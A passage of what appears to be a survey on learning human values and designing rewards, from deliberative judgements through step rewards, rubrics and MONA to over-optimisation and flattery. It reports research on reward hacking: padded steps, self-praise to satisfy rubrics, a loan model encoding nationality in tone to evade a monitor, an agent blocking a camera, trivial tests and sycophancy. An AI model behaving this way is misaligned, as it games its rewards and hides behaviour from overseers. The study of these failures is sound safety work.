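A respondent can also correct some of her own errors if she has time. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell expect direct answers to reflect mainly fast, intuitive judgement, but they want to capture slow deliberation as well. They suggest that a respondent may answer more accurately if she is asked which option she prefers in light of a particular argument than if she is simply asked which she prefers. The ideal, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, is the answer she would give if she knew everything relevant, had unlimited time and had help avoiding her biases.

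Careful answers take time, so one approach is to collect a few of them along with many quick ones, and train an algorithm to predict the careful answers. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) studies this problem. The project's code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of a headline about a city council voting to impeach its mayor. Anyone can guess in a second whether the headline is true, but they would need to do research to be sure.

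According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, participants used an app called ThinkAgain to judge politicians' statements and answer estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave better answers when they had more time to think and do research. The researchers then compared several algorithms for predicting these more careful answers. One was collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who have responded similarly before.

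The project did not go as well as hoped. The subtitle of the slides *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018) is a joke about spending a million dollars cleverly to "get no conference paper out of it". Ought, a non-profit that worked on the project, lists the app as discontinued on its web page *Predicting Slow Judgments*. The page also connects the task to "AI-complete" problems, which a machine could solve only with roughly human abilities in every area.

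Shared errors may also have made the task hard. Quick guesses help most when their errors are independent. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of guessing correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if most people underestimate how heavy whales are, the majority will be wrong however many of them guess. An algorithm can correct a shared error only if it has enough careful answers to similar questions to recognise it, and it was supposed to replace those careful answers. Current language models can look up a whale's weight, which makes factual questions much easier, but they can't look up what Bob would want after a month of thinking about cigarettes.

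Giving people more time also helps only if their reasoning improves their answers. Irving and Askell discuss debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who gave the most true and useful information. Debate could help a judge notice her biases, but a judge who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed might end up more prejudiced. Irving and Askell suspect debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability, which nobody can find by theory alone. They therefore call for experiments in which people play the AI systems as well as the judge. Social scientists with no background in machine learning can run these without waiting for better AI.

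### Showing instead of doing

People may behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. A cook, for example, may hold up the salt jar before using it if an apprentice is watching. Ho et al. (2016) found that people who were trying to teach a task gave different demonstrations from people who were simply doing it. Even ordinary IRL algorithms learned more from the teaching demonstrations, although these algorithms assume that the person is just doing the task.

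A learner could go further and take into account that the human is teaching. If the cook always holds up anything important, the robot can infer that whatever she didn't hold up is unimportant. In 2019, Milli and Dragan studied what happens if this assumption is wrong.

Suppose a robot has to work out whether a cook minds it walking on a rug, and both answers are equally likely at first. The cook can cross the rug, walk past its edge, or make a wide loop around it.

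| Cook | Across | Past the edge | Wide loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds, just walking | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Doesn't mind, just walking | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Minds, teaching | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Doesn't mind, teaching | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Unless she crosses the rug, a robot that assumes she is just walking should conclude that she minds. A robot that assumes she is teaching should conclude this only if she makes the wide loop. The next table shows how often each robot is right.

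| | Robot assumes walking | Robot assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She is just walking | 70% | 60% |
| She is teaching | 95% | 100% |

A robot that assumes the person is teaching gains 5 percentage points if she is and loses 10 if she isn't. Milli and Dragan study a general model of this situation, in which the person and the robot have the same objective. They prove that the worst case for a literal robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, is never worse than for a robot that assumes she is. When she isn't teaching, the literal robot interprets her behaviour as well as possible, so the other robot can't do better. When she is teaching, she chooses demonstrations that help the literal robot, so it does at least as well as when she isn't.

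This argument concerns the worst case, so a designer who is confident that people are teaching could still gain by assuming it. But people may also teach when nobody has asked them to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 by Treiman and co-authors, in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm they thought the system should have. For example, a person who rejects unfair offers more often when training an AI than when playing for herself may be showing it what she considers right, but she may also be misrepresenting what she would accept. Asking respondents whether they are reporting a preference or setting an example might remove this ambiguity, but telling them how the system will use their answers won't.

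### Whose values remain

Debiasing can replace a person's values with the researcher's. Suppose a person goes to a party instead of doing housework. If the researcher decides that the party was a temptation and the housework a value, an assistant will keep reminding the person to clean. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden's warning against imagining a rational being inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If no such being exists, the values left after debiasing will depend on what the researcher chose to remove.

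Standards of good judgement also differ between communities. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be the correct choice in one community but not in another. A researcher who treats generosity as a failure to maximise income would wrongly correct for a value that the players hold on reflection.

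Steinhardt and Evans reply that refusing to promote Bob's smoking isn't paternalism, since the assistant would be acting on Bob's own values. This is a good answer if Bob doesn't value smoking, but somebody has to judge whether he does, and a paternalist would make the same claim about every habit he disapproved of. The reply needs evidence from something Bob has said or done, such as asking a friend to hide his cigarettes. The sophisticated walker who takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop provides this kind of evidence, because she treats her own future choice as a mistake.

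Leaving behaviour uncorrected also requires an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want. A learner that assumes Bob is nearly rational infers from his smoking that he wants to smoke. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that assuming near-rationality by default can be worse than learning nothing. The objection therefore applies to every model of human behaviour, though it is stronger when a researcher corrects people in ways they would reject.

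Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend their own method differently, saying that it changes how people express their preferences and not the underlying reward. Their experiments can't test this fully because the participants had just learned the reward from the researchers and had no values of their own about delivery vans. When people do have their own values, the choice of question may determine their answer. Bob may choose the evening with cigarettes when asked which has better immediate outcomes and the one without when asked which reflects better decision-making, and both answers could be sincere. A designer who uses only one of these questions has decided which of Bob's preferences the learner is trained on, so it would be safer to ask both and keep the answers separate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly propose collecting several sets of preferences that contain different information.

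Irving and Askell expect some disagreement about values to remain however much people reflect. They want an AI system to recognise this and look for an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. Such an action is easy to find in Bob's case, because an assistant can buy cigarettes when he asks for them but never suggest them. This barely inconveniences him if he values smoking, and it does not encourage him if he is trying to stop.

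## Step labels and written criteria in language models

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Sun and van der Schaar, in *Inverse-RLignment*, describe this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. As with a robot, developers can train the model to imitate people, in this case by copying answers they wrote, or reward it for a good final result. The first method is called supervised fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar show that it is the same as behaviour cloning, in which a robot learns to copy the demonstrator's action in each state.

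The comparison with IRL works well for tasks such as giving helpful advice, where examples are plentiful and nobody can write down the reward. It works less well in mathematics, where a program can often check the final answer. That gives the developer part of the intended reward, which an IRL learner never has. The developer also knows the transitions exactly, so a model can produce thousands of new attempts without breaking anything.

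Written answers are also unusual demonstrations because they can omit most of the behaviour that produced them. A textbook proof leaves out the dead ends, for example, whereas the learner that watched Alice also saw the days on which she did nothing.

### People marking steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained some versions of their 70-billion-parameter model to imitate written solutions. They gave other versions only five worked examples, then trained them on whichever of their own attempts reached the right answer.

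The team also trained two reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. The outcome reward model learned from final answers, and the process reward model learned from 9,856 step labels. To produce these labels, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and later steps as incorrect.

| How the model trained | What chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
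|---|---|---|---|
| On its own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On its own correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding final answers produced almost as many correct answers as imitation, with far less human work. But many more of those correct answers were reached through wrong steps, which matters if a student is going to read the solution.

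Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed better with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Perhaps the easiest way to predict a wrong answer to a short problem is to detect a wrong step, though Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to be meaningful, because the 3.5% figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5% depending on which annotator's labels are used.

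Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. To avoid wasting labelers' time on obvious errors, they mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, which meant the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

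The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 99% give a score of 0.90, but lowering one of them to 20% reduces it to 0.18. Choosing from up to 1,860 attempts per problem, the model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

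The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which makes that comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process reward model to label the same solutions for smaller models, and the models trained on step labels still performed better. They think the earlier tie on GSM8K came from having few step labels, since in their own tests a small number of step labels also gave similar results to a large number of outcome labels.

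However, they used their reward model only to choose among a fixed model's attempts, and did not train a model to maximize the reward. Learned rewards usually go wrong during such training.

### Labels from the model's own attempts

Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates step labels automatically. It cuts off a solution after a given step and has a language model finish it eight times. If three of these eight completions, called rollouts, reach the known correct answer, the step gets a "soft" label of 3/8, and a "hard" label of 1 because at least one rollout succeeded.

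Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on hard labels raised a small model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. An outcome reward model raised it to only 81.8% and 31.3%. The hard labels required no human work beyond the answer key.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an ordinary step label marks whether a step is correct, which isn't the same as whether it is on the right path. A rollout label instead estimates the chance of success from that step onwards, so *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) treats learning from it as training a value model.

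The difference causes errors in both directions. If a step is wrong but each rollout has a 20% chance of repairing it or guessing the answer, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed 83% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of "correct". If a step is right but the problem is so difficult that each rollout has only a 5% chance of success, all eight will fail 66% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of "incorrect".

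In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training reward models on step labels from different sources and testing whether each could find the first mistake in a solution. The F1 score in the table is high only if a model finds real errors and does not flag correct solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | F1 for finding mistakes | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 answers |
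|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding mistakes, even though there were fewest of them. The last column reverses the order, though the differences are small and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that some attempts reach the right answer through faulty steps. A reward model that is good at finding faulty steps rejects these attempts, which lowers its score on a test that checks only final answers. Anyone who chose a reward model by that test could end up with the one that is worst at finding faulty steps.

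To fix this, they kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the language model agreed on where the mistake was. This left about 40% of the data, but training on it worked roughly as well as training on all of the language model's labels.

Rollouts also take a lot of computing, and *SCAN* (2025) lists this and noise as the main obstacles to using them. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method called OmegaPRM, which reduces the computing by using a binary search to find only the first mistake. In a 32-step solution, it tests the middle step first and then the middle of whichever half contains the mistake, so it needs about five tests instead of 32.

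### When step scores become the reward

If a model receives each step's score as a reward, it can increase its total by adding steps. Five correct steps scored 0.9 each total 4.5, and five more that only restate the problem, with the same scores, bring the total to 9. Jiaxuan Gao and co-authors reported in 2024 that models learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps. One of their remedies was to reward the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that the intermediate scores cancel. The same cancellation keeps potential shaping from changing which policy is optimal. A rollout label is close to the ideal potential because it estimates future success.

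According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek listed process reward models as a failed early attempt in its report on R1, its 2025 reasoning model. Outside neat mathematical problems, it was hard to define a step and hard to judge whether one was correct. Using a learned judge of steps also led to reward hacking, and retraining the judge required extra machinery.

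DeepSeek instead used rules that check the final answer and the format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, says DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models in this stage and added learned preference rewards only at the end, for general use.

The final-answer reward was enough for getting answers right, but not for making the output readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a first version trained without written examples was hard to read and mixed languages. The developers then collected thousands of demonstrations for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning, and added a hand-written proxy reward for sticking to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

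R1 shows that a strong reasoning model can be trained without step rewards. It is weaker evidence that step rewards can't work, since DeepSeek's failed attempts to use them came early in one project. DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in late 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, because a proof has no final answer to check. It trained one model to find faults in proofs and another to check that the faults were real.

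In 2026 researchers still disagree about how step rewards should be used. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that they help a learner work out which steps mattered, but warns against making them the main reward because models exploit systematic errors in these rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a similar objection and prefers checks that a program can run. It also describes two extensions of step rewards. One uses formal verification tools instead of human labels to train step judges. The other applies step rewards to agents, where the label has to come from the final outcome because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct.

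Many newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains such judges without an answer key, while *StepWiser* (2025) trains its judge on step labels derived from verified final answers. The written reasoning helps people see why a step got a low score, though the judge can still be wrong.

### Written criteria

No program can check whether medical advice is good, but a doctor can list what a good answer should contain. Such a list is called a rubric. A language model acts as the judge and marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually

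r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose someone writes that they have chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for using plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 6/8, or 0.75.

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 48,562 criteria written with the help of 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations. Repeating this for every training question would be too much work, so developers usually have language models write the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) gives the model a reference answer to work from, which keeps some expert knowledge in the criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) has a model look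 at answers of varying quality and list the ways an answer could fail.

Gunjal and co-authors' best method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training with a judge that gave each answer an overall mark without a rubric. Its judge read the rubric but still gave a single overall mark, so the criteria seem to have been more useful as guidance for the judge than as separate scores to add up. Viswanathan and co-authors improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five of their benchmarks and highlighted gains of 3 to 6 points on three of them.

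HealthBench also uses rubrics and a language model as judge, so a model that has learned to satisfy this kind of judge may do better on the test than it would with patients. The gains would be more convincing if doctors who had not seen the rubrics preferred the new answers.

A rubric is a proxy reward written in words. Like the designer's reward in Lavaland, it doesn't penalize anything its writer didn't think of. If the criteria only reward mentioning things, an answer that lists every possible cause of chest pain will score well, even if a frightened reader can't find the advice to call an ambulance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and co-authors saw their model begin answers by praising the user's question and go on to praise its own work. They wrote another rubric to detect this and used it in later training.

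That kind of repair depends on somebody noticing the problem. Rezaei and co-authors (2025) partly automated it by comparing answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version and turning the differences into new criteria. They reported gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. This makes sense because new faults appear as the model changes, which is also why people kept comparing clips throughout the Atari experiments. Rubrics have one clear advantage over a learned reward, in that a doctor can read a bad criterion and delete it.

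### Rewards inferred from written answers

Sun and van der Schaar's method is the closest to ordinary IRL, because it learns a reward from demonstrations and needs no comparisons. A standard way to do this is to train a classifier D to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward for answer y to question x is then

r(y|x) = log D(y|x) − log(1 − D(y|x))

An answer gets a reward of about 2.2 if the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being a demonstration, and a reward of 0 if the probability is 50%.

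The trouble is that a person, or a stronger model, writes differently from the model in training. The classifier can succeed by recognising a favourite verb or a way of laying out lists, and a model that optimises its score will copy the verb. Sun and van der Schaar avoid this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the demonstrations.
2. Train the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's answers.
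3. Have the fine-tuned model write several answers to each question, and keep the one with the highest reward.

Both sets of answers now come from nearly the same model, so they should differ mostly in what the model learned from the demonstrations. The method resembles T-REX with runs ranked by time, since it assumes that the later version is better and favors further changes of the same kind.

The demonstrations were 25,600 GPT-4 answers for a test of harmlessness and 42,700 for a test of helpfulness. GPT-4 also judged the results.

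| Task | Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Fine-tuned model alone | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmless | Reward learned from comparisons | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpful | Fine-tuned model alone | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpful | Reward learned from comparisons | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The inferred reward did about as well as one learned from human comparisons, even though it used none. But GPT-4 may favour answers that resemble its own, and the models were small, with at most 2 billion parameters. Sun and van der Schaar also used the reward only to choose among answers, and they warn that optimising it harder could lead to over-optimisation.

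A deeper limit is that the method treats whatever the demonstrators did as what they wanted, much like the planner-reward pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof in which people want exactly what they do. A perfect classifier's reward would be the logarithm of the factor by which fine-tuning changed an answer's probability. If the demonstrations are too long or too deferential, fine-tuning makes the model's answers longer or more deferential, and the reward favours answers that go further in that direction.

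Wulfmeier and co-authors (2024) used IRL instead of ordinary fine-tuning and found that it preserved more variety in a language model's answers at the same level of performance. Joselowitz and co-authors applied IRL to language models that had already learned from human feedback, and the inferred rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. They also found that different rewards could explain the same model, as expected from identifiability theory.

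### Approving a step before its outcome

Rollout labels make the reward for a step depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that for very capable systems this is dangerous, because an early step can set up a trick that pays off later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training adjusts each action only to increase the reward for that action:

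π(s) = argmax [ rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a) ]

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer can see beforehand that each step is worthwhile.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 1 for being valid, and the code then earns 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because their total reward is 2 rather than 1.6. MONA trains the first step without the later reward, so trivial tests have no advantage.

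Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern in practice. With the same rewards for each step, the model trained with MONA earned less training reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another test, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored lower, at about the best level possible without using nationality. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its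 automated graders do not have access to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, which avoids rewarding a model directly for how its reasoning looks.

The third test was a small grid on which an agent could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results from data that the MONA team released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in no runs and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

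However, that overseer's forecasts were perfect. Heath replaced them with forecasts from a simple learned model and again saw no cheating, but the agent did what it was supposed to do in only 11.9% of runs, so it had little chance to cheat. Heath also mostly ran each setting once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might produce either a useful agent or one that cheats.

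The forecast used for approval must not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on rollouts by a fixed copy of the model, the loan model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries and started cheating again. MONA therefore cannot base approval on labels like Math-Shepherd's, which also come from rollouts, even though they are the cheapest step labels to get.

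MONA also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn effective plans that the overseer can't follow. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either. In the programming test, for example, the model could hard-code the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and saw it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### How over-optimisation grows

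According to the theory of hackable proxies, a learned reward can mislead a model, and in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how quickly this happens. People could not have supplied enough judgements, so the team instead used a large "gold" reward model to label comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the answers with the gold model.

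As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. When the method was to pick the best of n answers, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.67 for the best of 4 answers and 1.18 for the best of 100. It peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400 and falls to 1.02 for the best of a million.

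Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. Developers without a gold model don't know where the peak is, so they usually have people rate samples regularly and stop training when the ratings no longer improve.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them rate it highly. Coste and co-authors (2023) found that this almost eliminated over-optimisation when picking the best of n answers in a set-up like Gao's. Eisenstein and co-authors (2023) were less optimistic because reward models trained on the same data often made the same mistakes. In Everitt and colleagues' result about corrupted rewards, a majority is likewise reliable only when the errors differ.

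### Length and flattery

Reward models tend to share the mistake of overvaluing length. People often prefer longer answers, and the reward model learns this faster than it learns what made those answers good. Singhal and co-authors (2023) found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback had brought in their tests, so much of the apparent gain in quality may have come from longer answers.

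Chen and co-authors (2024) corrected for the bias toward longer answers with ODIN, a reward model with two outputs. One output learns whatever correlates with length, and the other learns the rest. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second. Dubois and co-authors (2024) corrected an automatic test by estimating how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. This raised the test's correlation with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

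Removing the preference for long answers altogether can also remove detail that people want. For example, a recipe without the oven temperature is shorter but less useful. Somebody has to decide how much of the preference is an error, as somebody had to decide whether Bob's smoking was an error.

Flattery is harder to measure than length. Sharma and co-authors (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred well-written answers that agreed with a user's mistaken view over correct answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said its changes, which included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

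Papadatos and Freedman (2024) looked for signs of flattery in the internal activity of a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward when they found them. Choosing answers with the corrected reward reduced flattery in several open models. The correction is limited by the examples of flattery used to find those signs, so it may miss subtler forms.

Liang and co-authors (2025) instead showed evaluators a simulation of what would happen after the user followed the advice. Praise for a bad business plan looks less attractive to an evaluator who has seen the business fail in the simulation. But this makes the reward depend on outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues argue can encourage a model to cheat over several steps. They prefer to judge advice before its results are known and use other methods against flattery.
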